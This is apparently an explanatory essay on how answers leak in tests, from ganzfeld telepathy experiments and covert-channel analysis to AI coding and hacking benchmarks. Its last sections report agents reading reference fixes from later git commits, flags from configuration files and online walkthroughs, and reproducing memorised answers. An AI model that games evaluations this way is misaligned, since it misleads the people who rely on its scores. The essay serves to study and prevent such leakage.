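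In a joint statement in 1986, Hyman and Honorton agreed that neither selective reporting nor multiple analysis could reasonably explain the overall effect, but they still disagreed about whether it was evidence of ESP. They left the verdict to future experiments by a wider range of researchers under stricter standards, including tight security against leakage, documented tests of the randomisation, and reports full enough for a reader to reconstruct the procedure.

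### Computer control and the sender's room

Honorton's laboratory in Princeton had already begun a new series in 1983, which ran until its funding ran out in 1989. A computer chose the target from 160 still pictures and film clips, played it repeatedly to the sender, and put the four options in random order for the receiver. The experimenter didn't even know which four options would be used until they appeared on the receiver's screen. Two mentalists, stage performers who fake mind reading, approved the security. One was Daryl Bem, a psychologist Honorton had invited to look for weaknesses.

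Receivers scored 106 hits in 329 sessions, or 32%. Chance alone would produce a score at least that high about twice in a thousand tries. Later accounts often give 34% or 35%, which is roughly the rate when a final series of 25 sessions is included. Bem and Honorton analysed that series separately because the receivers' preferences for certain clips might have inflated its score. A leak that gave away the target in about one session in ten would be enough to produce the 32% rate.

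Hyman (1994), in *Anomaly or Artifact?*, judged these experiments better than any before them but found the tests of their randomisation inadequate. He also pointed out that the whole effect came from sessions with film clips, while results with still pictures were at chance. Honorton's team had predicted that film clips would do better. But the clips also had soundtracks, and Honorton himself had reported that the soundtrack leaked very faintly into the receiver's headphones in about 80% of film-clip sessions.

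Hyman also reported later that receivers picked the target 25% of the time when its clip had served as the target only once, 38% when it had done so three times, and 52% when it had done so six times or more. He suggested that repeated playing had worn the tape, so that a receiver might notice, perhaps unconsciously, that one clip looked different from the other three. One could test this by showing people the same four clips with no sender and no ganzfeld and asking them to pick one. If they picked the worn clip more than a quarter of the time, tape wear would be a real channel.

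In 1996 Wiseman, Smith and Kornbrot, in *Assessing Possible Sender-to-Experimenter Acoustic Leakage in the PRL Autoganzfeld*, proposed a longer route through the experimenter. The sender could hear the receiver's remarks over headphones, and might exclaim or stamp a foot in excitement when a remark matched the target. The experimenter, who was also listening to the receiver, sat 12 feet from the sender's room in an area with no soundproofing and might register the noise unconsciously. After the half hour, the experimenter read the remarks back to the receiver, pausing after each one for comments, and could stress the matching remark through a slight change of tone. In 165 sessions the experimenter also helped the receiver compare the remarks with the four clips.

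The last part of this route is plausible. A meta-analysis cited by the National Academies covered 345 studies of how experimenters' expectations affect their subjects, and found an average effect equal to a correlation of 0.33. The earlier steps are harder to judge. The sender's screen displayed an instruction to communicate "silently", with that word flashing. But the laboratory had added this rule because experimenters could sometimes hear the sender during early testing. In its 1983 annual report, the laboratory reported that new soundproofing allowed senders to become "more vocally involved", although they still had instructions to keep quiet. Experimenters were supposed to abandon a session if they heard anything from the sender's room, but this would not have helped with sounds they didn't consciously notice.

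Wiseman and colleagues tried to find out how well the soundproofing worked. The published report said only that the walls of the sender's room were double, although Bem and Honorton had assured readers that it contained whatever detail they were likely to need. One former member of the team first remembered fibreglass between the panels and later some kind of foam. Another didn't know and thought Honorton would have known, but Honorton had died in 1992. Nobody could produce a plan of the building.

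There was no recording of the sender either. The intercom carried sound into the sender's room but not out of it. This closed one channel, but it also meant that nobody could check afterwards whether senders had kept quiet. Computer control similarly removed the second experimenter who used to sit with the sender, who knew the target but could also have witnessed any noise.

### A channel list for the ganzfeld

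In 1997, Julie Milton and Richard Wiseman published *Guidelines for Extrasensory Perception Research*, a book of precautions for people designing such experiments. Such guidelines work as a channel list drawn up in advance, with each precaution meant to close a particular route. The table applies this idea to the ganzfeld, using the routes that came up in the dispute. It tracks the target's identity from the choice of target to the recording of the score.

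| Where the answer is | How it could affect the score | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The random choice of target | Popular pictures come up as targets too often | A tested random number generator, with a check on the targets it chose |
| The picture the sender handles | Fingerprints, smudges or warmth | An untouched duplicate set for judging |
| The video player | Faint soundtrack in the receiver's headphones, or wear on the tape | Separate sound equipment and unworn copies |
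| The sender | Noises that reach the receiver or the experimenter | Soundproofing measured on site, and a sealed recording of the sender's room |
| An experimenter who knows or suspects the target | Tone of voice or advice during judging | Judging without an experimenter present |
| The score sheet | Mistakes or changes that favour the target | Automatic scoring, with a second record held elsewhere |

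Each row is simple, and a careful experimenter could probably have written most of them in 1974. But a change that closes one channel can open another. Switching to film clips removed fingerprints but introduced soundtracks and tape wear. A list written for the old equipment would have missed both, so the experimenter has to review the list after each change to the design.

The list also has to allow for cheating. The Skeptic's Dictionary stresses that experimenters can't assume that none of their subjects are tricksters. One of the Princeton mentalists certified the system as secure against deception by subjects, but his statement didn't cover an honest experimenter hearing a thump through the wall.

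### Other laboratories try the ganzfeld

*Does Psi Exist?* (Milton and Wiseman, 1999) combined the results of 30 ganzfeld studies that began in 1987 or later, when their designers could have read the joint statement. The studies came from seven laboratories and contained 1,198 trials. Their combined z score was 0.70, and chance alone would produce a score at least that high about one time in four. Film clips did no better than still pictures in the new studies that compared them.

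Milton and Wiseman considered whether the Princeton score came from a leak or a statistical artefact that other laboratories had avoided, but they didn't claim to have shown this. They wrote that none of the suspected leaks seemed strong enough to explain the Princeton results "in any immediately compelling way". They also considered whether the Princeton conditions had favoured ESP and the new ones hadn't. They tried to check whether the new studies had used equally outgoing, creative or believing participants, but too few studies had reported these traits.

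Defenders of the ganzfeld objected to Milton and Wiseman's choice of studies. According to Psi Encyclopedia, the pair included a large unsuccessful study that used music instead of pictures, and left out a very successful one by Kathy Dalton that was about to be published. A later group asked students who didn't know the results to rate how closely 40 studies had followed the standard procedure. The more standard studies scored higher, with about 31% hits. In 2010 Lance Storm and colleagues counted 483 hits in 1,498 trials from 29 newer studies, or about 32%. Hyman replied that nobody had independently replicated the effect and that pooling studies was no substitute for independent replication. Pooley (2024), in *Optimising methodological practices within psychology*, examined these competing meta-analyses and found that the choice of studies influenced their outcomes.

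The replications provide limited evidence about leakage. A failed replication at another laboratory suggests that something about the original laboratory mattered, but doesn't show whether it was the wall, the headphones or the company. A successful one doesn't rule out a leak in the original experiment either, since laboratories that follow the same procedure may share the same leak.

### Who has to prove a leak?

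Wiseman and colleagues showed that sound could have carried the answer at Princeton, but nobody has shown that it did. Parapsychologists and critics disagree about whether that possibility is enough reason to disregard the 32% result.

The experimenters claim to have excluded every normal explanation, so any normal channel they left open is a gap in their argument, whether or not information passed through it. Because they ran the laboratory, they could easily have measured the soundproofing or recorded the sender, which critics can't do after it has closed. If critics had to prove that information had leaked, experimenters who kept poor records would be harder to refute than those who kept good ones.

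Parapsychologists reply that this standard makes their claim impossible to establish, because a critic can always think of one more route. They argue that an objection that would apply to any experiment is not evidence against a particular one. The parapsychologist John Palmer complained in 1986 that critics proposed normal explanations without assessing how plausible they were. Wiseman and colleagues agree that such criticism falls below scientific standards. They sent drafts of their paper to both sides, and corrected it when one of the original experimenters denied that senders had been encouraged to speak. Honorton tried to answer the critics with evidence by comparing flawed and sound studies, and on handling cues he largely succeeded.

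The Princeton records weren't enough to determine whether the headphone leak had affected the scores. The obvious test is to compare scores from before and after the laboratory repaired the equipment, but Milton and Wiseman point out that experimenters began helping receivers to judge at around the same time, which may have opened a new channel as the old one closed. Other comparisons involved too few sessions to be decisive. Some analyses supported a leak and others counted against one.

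Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two conclusions, that the Princeton score came from a leak and that the score fails to establish telepathy. The first requires evidence that a leak operated, and nobody has enough. For the second, a critic only has to describe a specific route, show that the precautions didn't close it, and show that it could have carried enough information to matter. Saying that there must have been a leak somewhere does none of this. Wiseman and colleagues did most of it, although without the wall they couldn't tell how much sound got through.

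The weight a reader should give a possible leak also depends on how likely telepathy seemed beforehand. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that a laboratory like Princeton has a leak big enough to produce a score of 32%, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that telepathy exists and would produce the same score. Both would explain the score equally well, so after seeing it the reader should still think a leak 500 times as likely as telepathy. Another reader, who agrees about the leak but gives telepathy a 1 in 10 chance, should think telepathy twice as likely as a leak. The two can agree on every fact about the wall and the headphones and still draw opposite conclusions. Bem and Honorton accept that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, so they can dispute the first reader's numbers but can hardly object to the method.

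This is also why the same open channel casts less doubt on an ordinary claim. If a schoolchild scores 32% on a test where guessing would average 25%, a thin wall gives little reason to doubt that the child knew a few answers.

An experimenter can avoid most of the argument by choosing the target after the receiver has answered. Pooley describes ganzfeld studies of this kind, which test for precognition, or knowledge of the future, instead of telepathy. A whisper, smudge or soundtrack can't give away a target that hasn't been chosen yet, so the experimenter doesn't have to list such cues. The remaining routes are through the software, which might choose targets predictably, let the receiver's answer affect the choice, or record a miss as a hit. Pooley's project hired a programmer from outside the research team to check the software for faults, a precaution she says is uncommon in both parapsychology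 and psychology.

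## How can an evaluator list channels systematically?

Ganzfeld researchers and their critics built their list of channels over two decades, mostly by noticing problems in completed experiments. Computer scientists faced a similar task in the early 1970s, when they asked how a program that handles private data might pass it to the wrong person. They had an advantage because a computer system has a written design, which an analyst can check part by part. The analyst may then find channels that nobody would have thought of otherwise.

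### Confining a program

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, such as a company running a payroll program on its staff's salaries. The customer wants the results but doesn't want the program's owner to receive the data. Lampson called this the confinement problem and listed the ways a program might get around the customer's precautions.

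The program might store the data until its owner next uses it. It might write the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory, put it in a temporary file that the owner reads before it disappears, or send the owner a message. It could encode a few bits in the bill, since the owner gets a copy.

The confined program could also use file locks. Some systems stop a program from writing to a file while another program is reading it. The confined program could open a file to signal 1 and leave it closed to signal 0, and a program belonging to the owner could read the signal by trying to open the same file. With two more files to synchronize them, the programs could transmit a long stream of bits. Finally, the confined program could vary how heavily it used the machine, and the owner's program could detect the change in performance.

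Lampson sorted these routes into three kinds. Storage channels are files and other places the program can write to and the owner can later read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, exist to carry some other information to the owner. Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, are not meant to carry information. (Later writers use "covert channel" more broadly, to include tricks with file locks.) A test can have all three. A forgotten answer file is a storage channel, the wording of the instructions is a legitimate one, and the time the scoring program takes is a covert one.

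Lampson considered it impractical to use the simplest remedy, forbidding the program to call any other program, because even reading a file involves the operating system. He instead proposed letting it call only programs that are also confined or that the customer trusts. But a trusted program has to guard against every possible leak, so its designers must "enumerate them all" and then block each one. Lampson thought an operating system had a surprisingly large but finite number of channels, and he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify all of them in even a moderately complex system. For the sake of argument, he treated his own list as sufficient because it covered every possibility he could think of.

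For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed letting the customer decide what they carry. The customer can work out the bill from published prices, and the operating system can slow the program down or add pointless disk reads so that its effect on the machine follows a pattern the customer has set. Lampson expected this to be inefficient and suggested limiting a covert channel's capacity as an alternative with less overhead. Steven Lipner replied in 1975. According to Purdue University lecture slides, he concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but closing covert ones seemed to slow the system unreasonably.

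In a test of an AI agent, the hidden answers correspond to the customer's data, and the agent to the program's owner. The evaluator therefore has to confine the programs that handle the answers, such as the scorer and the script that prepares each task. These programs are usually not meant to leak, but they can still leave information where the agent will find it.

### The shared resource matrix

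Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) replaced the list of examples with a table that an analyst fills in from a description of the system. The method is still taught, and UC Davis' lecture slides *Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) include it among the ways to detect covert channels.

The analyst first lists the shared resources, which are anything that more than one process (running program) can read or change. Each row of the table is one attribute of a shared resource. A file may need several rows, because a process that can't read its contents may still be able to tell whether it is locked. Each column is an operation, such as writing to a file or locking it. The analyst writes R in a cell if the operation refers to the attribute and M if the operation modifies it. A cell can contain both letters or neither.

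An operation can refer to an attribute without displaying it. In UT Austin's *Detecting Covert Channels*, for example, reading a file refers to the file's existence, because a process whose read fails may learn that the file isn't there. Kemmerer's operation for writing to a file first checks that the file is locked and that the current process locked it, so he marks both attributes R, along with the current process's identity and the buffer that holds the new text. He marks the file's contents M. In code, the analyst has to include every attribute that determines which path the program takes, even if the program never copies its value.

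Next, the analyst looks for indirect flows. Suppose logging in refers to the password file and updates a list of active users, and another operation reads that list. The second operation never opens the password file, but what it reads could depend on a password. To find such flows with Kemmerer's method, the analyst takes each R and looks along its row for an M. If there is one, the analyst adds an R to the original column for every attribute the modifying operation refers to. The analyst repeats this until there are no more Rs to add. Kemmerer calls the result the transitive closure of the matrix.

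The completed table shows where to look for channels. Kemmerer gives four minimum conditions for a storage channel:

- The sender and receiver both have access to the same attribute.
- The sender can make the attribute change.
- The receiver can detect the change.
- They have some way to start communicating and keep their actions in the right order.

Rows missing an R or an M fail these conditions, so the analyst can discard them immediately. The fourth condition takes more thought because the analyst has to come up with a sequence of events in which the channel would work.

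In Kemmerer's sample system, one process may read a certain file and another may only write to it. The rules forbid the first process from sending information to the second. But the first can open the file to signal 1 or leave it closed to signal 0. The second reads the signal by trying to lock the file, which fails if the file is open. Using many files, they could transmit data quickly.

For each reference to a shared attribute, the analyst reaches one of four verdicts: the sender and receiver already have a legal way to communicate, the receiver learns nothing useful, the sender and receiver are the same process, or there is a potential channel. In Kemmerer's sample system, which has eight operations, the only attributes that turned out to be potential storage channels were whether a file was locked and which processes were reading it.

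Timing channels are harder to find this way. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes and the receiver measures the delay with a clock, so the analyst has to think of putting a clock in the table. Kemmerer found one after adding a row for a clock and an operation that let a process give up the processor early. UT Austin teaches students that the method doesn't work for timing channels, while the US government's 1993 *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline* says that it applies to them in principle but offers no specific help in identifying them.

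### A matrix for a coding test

Suppose an AI agent has to fix a bug that the maintainers of a public software project fixed long ago, and the evaluator scores the agent's work with hidden tests. Five resources could carry information about the answers: the project's history, a configuration file, a package server, the scorer's log and a cache shared between runs. The matrix also needs a row for the answers (the maintainers' fix and the hidden tests) so that the evaluator can see which operations depend on them.

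There are five operations:

- **Prepare:** The harness copies the project with its full history, which includes the fix. It also reads the scorer's log from earlier runs, works out a time limit for each hidden test, and writes the limits and test names in the configuration file.
- **Read file:** The agent opens the history or the configuration file. It can't open the log.
- **Install:** The agent asks for a software package. The installer gets the server's address from the configuration file and looks in the cache. If the package isn't there, it downloads it from the server and saves a copy.
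- **Score:** The scorer runs the hidden tests within their time limits, keeps compiled copies of them in the cache, and writes the results to the log.
- **Publish:** The maintainers put a new version of the project, including the fix, on the public package server.

In the table, brackets show the indirect references that the evaluator adds at the second stage.

| | Prepare | Read file | Install | Score | Publish |
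|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix and hidden tests | R | (R) | (R) | R | R |
| Project history | M | R | | | |
| Configuration file | (R), M | R | R | R | |
| Package server | (R) | (R) | R | (R) | M |
| Scorer's log | R | (R) | (R) | (R), M | |
| Shared cache | (R) | (R) | R, M | R, M | |

The agent can't open the scorer's log, so the log's row starts with no R under "Read file". But "Prepare" reads the log and then modifies the configuration file, which the agent can read, so the evaluator adds an R there. "Score" refers to the hidden tests and modifies the log, so the evaluator also adds an R in the top row, for the hidden tests. By the end, the table has 22 references, 11 of them direct.

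Both of the agent's operations now have an R in the top row, so either one may give it information about the answers. The evaluator must then check whether each route would work in practice. Kemmerer's sender and receiver cooperate, whereas this scorer isn't trying to tell the agent anything. The scorer and the agent need no agreed code, but the information must be there before the agent looks for it, and the agent must be able to interpret it.

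The history is an obvious channel, since the agent can look up the later change and copy it. The configuration file reveals less. If it listed a hidden test called "refund_on_leap_day", the agent would learn which unusual case to handle, but not how. If it held only one time limit for the whole set of tests, the agent would probably learn nothing useful from it. The log matters here only for what "Prepare" copies from it into the configuration file.

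The evaluator should split the package server's row in two and give each row its own verdict. Downloading ordinary packages is a legal use of the server, but downloading a later version of the same project gives the agent the fix. Kemmerer similarly gives separate rows to different attributes of a file.

Whether the cache is a channel depends on the order of events. In the first run, the scorer puts the compiled tests there after the agent has finished, so that agent can't use them, but an agent in the second run could find them. Even without access to the compiled tests, the second agent could infer from an unusually fast install that an earlier run had downloaded the package. Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, describes a demonstration in which text typed into one process appeared in another a little later, with a few errors, because the second process could observe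 the first one's effect on the machine. The writer concluded that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel".

Kemmerer's verdict that the sender and receiver are the same process also needs care when the evaluator gives the agent several attempts at the same task. An agent that saves something in the cache and reads it back during the same run learns nothing new, but an earlier attempt could leave material for a later one. This is like the first route on Lampson's list, a program that remembers data between uses.

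The evaluator can reuse the matrix to check repairs. If "Prepare" copies only the history from before the fix and stops reading the log, all four indirect references under "Read file" disappear. "Install" still has an R in the top row, because of the package server and the cache.

### Manuals and source code

A matrix can be no more accurate than the description it is built from. The US guide, part of the government's *Rainbow Books* series, compares two analyses of three internal variables in Xenix, a version of Unix. One analysis relied on the reference manuals, and the other used an automated tool on the source code of a secure version of the system. The manuals omitted about half of the operations that could read or modify one variable, and a third of those for another.

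The manual for a test harness might similarly state that each run starts with a clean environment, while the code leaves the cache in place. The guide also describes a careful comparison of a Honeywell system with its formal specification, which found that much of the code, including code for debugging and monitoring performance, had no counterpart in the specification. The system's designers considered this code irrelevant to security, but its variables could still provide storage channels. The scorer's log in the coding test is a similar case, since an engineer may add it to diagnose crashes without thinking of it as part of the test.

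Analysing code can produce many false alarms. In one example from the guide, an automated tool reported 117 illegal flows in a 20-line program, and all but one were false. A tool may report that information could flow from one variable to another even though the program only permits this after a security check. The work can also be slow. One method that took such checks into account required two programmer-years to apply by hand to the secure version of Xenix.

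### Noninterference

With a matrix, the evaluator still has to think of the right rows. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, started instead from what the receiver can see. They called one group of users noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group can see. If this holds, no information can pass from the first group to the second, so the analyst doesn't need to list the possible routes.

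The US guide gives a version for two users, X and Y. Let w be any sequence of actions that ends with an action by Y, and let Y(w) be what Y sees after that last action. Let w/X be the same sequence with all of X's actions deleted. Then X is noninterfering with Y if, for every possible w,

Y(w) = Y(w/X).

In the coding test, X could be the scorer and Y the agent. In one possible sequence, the scorer finishes a run and the agent installs a package in the next. If the scorer's compiled tests are in the cache and the agent can see them, deleting the scorer's actions from the sequence changes what the agent sees. The equation then fails, so the scorer can interfere with the agent. The sequence can be any length, so the definition also covers information that appears only after a long delay.

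Nobody can check every sequence individually, but the unwinding theorem, which Goguen and Meseguer proved later, reduces the work to checking single steps. Two states of the system are equivalent for Y if Y would see the same outputs in both, now and after any further actions. X is noninterfering with Y if and only if every action by X leaves the system in a state equivalent, for Y, to the one before it. The analyst therefore has to show that no single action by the scorer has an effect the agent could ever see.

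A complete channel analysis would prove this property for everything that handles the answers, but the proof would apply only to a mathematical model of the system. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the model includes everything the system shows its users, and they don't try to describe the other ways users can presumably get information. If the evaluator's model includes the text that an installation prints but not how long the installation takes, the proof won't rule out a timing channel. Goguen and Meseguer also require a separate check that the code matches the design, including low-level features such as memory management.

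A valid proof could still miss two other kinds of leak. Goguen and Meseguer set aside the problem of users who infer forbidden information from permitted information. For example, if the correct option in a multiple-choice test is usually the longest, a subject could find it from the question alone. The definition also covers only what happens after the system's starting state. If a model memorised the fix in training, the fix is already part of the agent when the test begins, so deleting the scorer's actions won't remove it.

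The guide described noninterference as optimistic because the analyst sets out to prove that no interference exists. It said that applying the method by hand to a large system might be impractical, and that automated tools were not yet available. But according to the guide, noninterference has advantages over the other methods because it avoids false alarms and lets analysts check parts of a system separately. Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both noninterference and the matrix to the design of a real system, the Honeywell Secure Ada Target, and found that each method had strengths and weaknesses.

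### Rules from machine learning

Researchers who build predictive models face a simpler version of the problem. Their models usually can't open files or install packages, so any leaked answers must be in the data. Kaufman and colleagues, who define leakage by what information is legitimately available, proposed a rule that a model may use only information from before the outcome it predicts. For example, a model that predicts which patients have an infection shouldn't use records of antibiotics prescribed after the diagnosis. To apply the rule, the researcher needs a reliable date for each piece of data, but doesn't have to work out how the antibiotics would reveal the diagnosis.

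Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, compiled 20 reviews of published machine-learning research that had found errors in 329 papers across 17 fields. This total isn't an estimate of how common leakage is in science, because the reviews covered different kinds of papers and several didn't report how many they had checked. The proportions also varied widely. One review found problems in all 62 of its radiology papers, and another in three of nine papers on IT operations.

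They classified leakage into eight types, in three groups:

- **Training and test data aren't properly separate.** The researcher has no test set, processes the two sets together, uses both to choose the model's inputs, or has the same cases in both.
- **The model uses an illegitimate input,** such as the antibiotics.
- **The test data don't represent the question being studied.** The model trains on data from later than the test cases, the two sets contain related cases such as scans of the same patient, or the test cases are a biased selection.

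Their definition of leakage is broader than the one used here, because it includes the last type, biased selection, which can make a model look better than it is without giving it any answers.

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars. Several papers had claimed that complex models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. None of these claims held up once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage. They found that a reader could not have detected any of the errors from the papers alone, and proposed that researchers fill in a standard information sheet with the details needed to check for each type of leakage.

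*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for tests of AI agents. Zhu, Jin and colleagues compiled it from 17 widely used benchmarks, problems other researchers had reported, and their own experience building benchmarks. Separate parts of the checklist cover whether a task requires the ability it is meant to measure, whether the scoring is correct, and how evaluators report the results.

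Several items in the first part concern leakage. Evaluators should clear all data from earlier tasks. This item came from a problem in KernelBench, a programming benchmark that left correct answers in the memory of a graphics processor, where agents could read them. Evaluators should also isolate the agent from the correct answers, and freeze the environment when they release the benchmark so that the agent doesn't depend on websites that change. They should also investigate odd results in pilot runs. For example, an agent that succeeds only on the difficult tasks may have found a shortcut.

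Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to assess ten benchmarks and found flaws in the tasks of seven, though not all the flaws were leaks. Some tasks were impossible, for example. They also used it while developing a cybersecurity benchmark, CVE-Bench, and reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. A checklist compiled from past failures can be useful, but like Lampson's list, it reflects the problems its authors had come across or thought of.

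### Comparing the methods on the coding test

The coding test shows where these methods overlap. The table below assumes the evaluator applies Kaufman and colleagues' rule by excluding everything dated after the original bug report, except the files written for the test.

| Channel | Would the matrix reveal it? | Would the time rule? | Would the checklist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix in the project history | Yes | Yes, since the fix came after the bug report | Yes, if the evaluator checks the history for answers |
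| Test names in the configuration file | Yes | No, because the rule exempts this file | Possibly, when isolating the agent from the answers |
| Later version on the package server | Only if "Publish" is a column | Yes | Not by freezing the server after the fix came out |
| Scorer's log, through the configuration file | Yes, through the indirect references | No, for the same reason | Yes, when clearing data from earlier runs |
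| Compiled tests in the shared cache | Yes | No, if the scorer's files are exempt | Yes, when clearing data from earlier runs |

An evaluator who follows Kemmerer closely would discard the package server's row as harmless. They would list only the test system's operations, and the project's maintainers aren't part of that system, so "publish" would be missing and the row would have no M. With the time rule, the evaluator would exclude the new version of the project without having to know who published it or why.

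Freezing the server, as the checklist recommends, could give false reassurance, because a copy from the benchmark's release date may still contain the fixed version of the project. Benchmarks of this kind use old bugs, which may have been fixed years before the release. The evaluator needs a copy from before the fix, or has to block later versions of that project.

The matrix is better suited to finding the configuration file and the log, because both belong to the evaluator's own machinery, where dates are little help, and neither looks like an answer key. Using the matrix's indirect references, the evaluator can trace a route from the hidden tests to the log and then to a file the agent can open. An evaluator using the checklist might find the same route, but would have to recognise that a list of time limits contains information about the answers. A noninterference proof should fail for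 all five channels if the evaluator's model of the system is detailed enough, but the failed proof may not immediately show which channel caused the failure.

The matrix as drawn doesn't show whether the model saw the fix during training. An evaluator checking for Kapoor and Narayanan's first group of errors would compare the training data with the test. The evaluator could add this channel to the matrix with a row for the weights, which store what the model learned, and a column for training. Training reads the public project and modifies the weights, and the agent depends on the weights whenever it acts. That puts an R in the top row for everything the agent does, even if the evaluator has deleted the history, emptied the cache and disconnected the package server.

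## Through which channels have answers leaked in AI evaluations?

In the imaginary coding test, the model's weights could still leak answers after the evaluator had closed every other channel. Real evaluators have found leaks through the weights and through most of the other channels in that test. They have also found leaks through channels missing from its matrix, such as web pages updated after the event an AI system had to predict, and software supplied by the companies whose agents were taking the test.

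### The model's weights

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or request that the project's developers have since resolved. As in the imaginary coding test, hidden tests score the model's work and the real fix is public, so the model may have read it in training.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that began when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the project the task was about, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

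OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the test. GPT-5 had the description, reference fix and hidden tests for each task, and 15 turns to draw out details. Since it could have inadvertently given away answers in its questions, OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for hints. All three models could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini gave the fix and its line numbers from a task's identifier alone, and Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. These replies prove that the models had been exposed to some tasks, but not how many points this added to any model's score.

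The audit also found faults in the tests, which make a memorised fix more useful. OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had engineers review them. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", which is not named in the description. A good programmer who chose another name would fail, while a model that remembered the fix could pass. OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen the tasks were more likely to pass for this sort of reason.

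Evaluators can't easily remove memorized answers from a finished model, so they usually change the test. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where its checks found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model reproduced a complete fix. After a second audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. For new tests, it favours tasks that experts write privately. If a test has to be public, OpenAI suggests password protection and canary strings, which are distinctive strings that protect a test only if developers use them to filter test material out of their training data.

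### The prompt and the files supplied

Sometimes the question contains part of the answer. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) examined tests in which a model must work out from an issue which file needs changing. In 63 of 199 benchmark issues, the text named at least one of the files that the reference fix changed. The rate was similar in a control group of issues, at 57 of 199, so the benchmark's designers hadn't done anything unusual; people who report bugs often name the file.

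Whether this is a leak depends on what the test measures. A programmer repairing the bug would normally have the whole report, including the file name, but if the test is to find the file, the name gives away the answer. The audit paired each benchmark issue with a control and dropped every pair in which either one named a file, which removed about half of the pairs. The remaining benchmark issues were much shorter than the dropped ones (172 words against 328), so the cleaned test covers a different sort of bug report. The audit searched only for exact names, so it would have missed a clear description of the file.

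An answer can also leak through a file that the evaluator forgot about. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, in which the subject breaks into a vulnerable system or examines files to find a secret string called a flag. CAISI found that agents had read one of these flags in a task's configuration file, where someone had included it by accident. Evaluators can fix a leak like this by deleting the string.

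An evaluator can look for such strings before the test begins. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) runs a script over everything the agent can see, including its files, the record of calls to the model and the event log, and a person then reads each match in context. Across seven tasks the script produced 348 matches, none of them a real leak. The script was deliberately oversensitive, and it picked up the phrase "ground truth", which agents use for test cases they have made up themselves. A search like this takes little effort, but it finds only the strings that its designers thought to look for.

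### The project's history

Git, the standard software for tracking changes to code, stores each saved change as a commit. A benchmark designer who copies a project and resets it to the version with the bug may leave the later commits in the copy, including the one that fixed the bug.

Other users had found that later commits could leak answers in SWE-bench Verified, so CAISI searched its own transcripts for this problem. Claude Opus 4 had looked at some later commits, but CAISI found no case in which it had seen the reference fix for its task. Mohl and colleagues describe a transcript in which a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the commit with the fix, noted that the code it was working on didn't contain it yet, and wrote an identical patch, including the explanatory comments.

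The AI company Poolside noticed the channel because a version of its Laguna M.1 model improved by 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64% on SWE-Bench Pro (Adams, Patankar and Martin, *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, 2026). This would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models, but its scores on other benchmarks hadn't jumped. The agent was finding reference fixes in the project history. Someone had reported this problem with SWE-Bench Pro the year before, and Poolside found it in several related benchmarks too. SWE-PolyBench's ready-made task files didn't have the leak, but an evaluator who rebuilt them with the benchmark's code would have reintroduced it.

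Two papers measured how scores changed when the later commits were removed. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) found that the leak had inflated scores on SWE-Bench Pro by up to 6.9 percentage points. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) examined the 300 tasks of SWE-bench-Multilingual. Its software had removed later commits only from Python projects. For other languages, it had cut the link to the online copy of the project but left the local history in place, where an agent could look up the number of the change that fixed the bug. After a proper clean-up, none of the eight models compared scored higher. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2. The leak had therefore raised Opus 4.7 by six points relative to Qwen, distorting the gap between them as well as their individual scores.

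Only some of the history is a leak, because a programmer fixing the bug at the time could have read the earlier commits. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, counts a commit as a leak if it comes after the version the agent starts from, cites the same issue and changes the same files as the reference fix. It treats reading an older version of a file as legitimate. Text that matches the reference fix isn't a leak either if it was already in the starting code, since a fix may move or copy existing lines.

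These rules don't settle every case. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair a Go package for cleaning up web pages. The bug description mentioned that an earlier version had worked, so the agent searched the history for the issue number and opened the commit it found. When a bug breaks something that used to work, an older commit may already contain the answer, and *FrogNano*'s rules would allow the agent to read it. The vulnerability benchmark's standard set-up instead replaces the entire history with a single commit containing the buggy code. This is safer and easier to check, but it removes information that a working programmer would have.

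### The open internet and package servers

The same fix is usually available online. CAISI built an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating, and people checked each successful case it reported. On the 40 Cybench tasks, CAISI found three instances of GPT-5 solving a challenge with an answer from the internet, and one of o3 doing so. Competitors often publish walkthroughs after a competition ends. In one transcript, GPT-5 downloaded some walkthroughs, searched them for "HTB", the letters that mark a flag in that competition, and submitted the match. CAISI found no such cases among the other models it checked, which included Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1.

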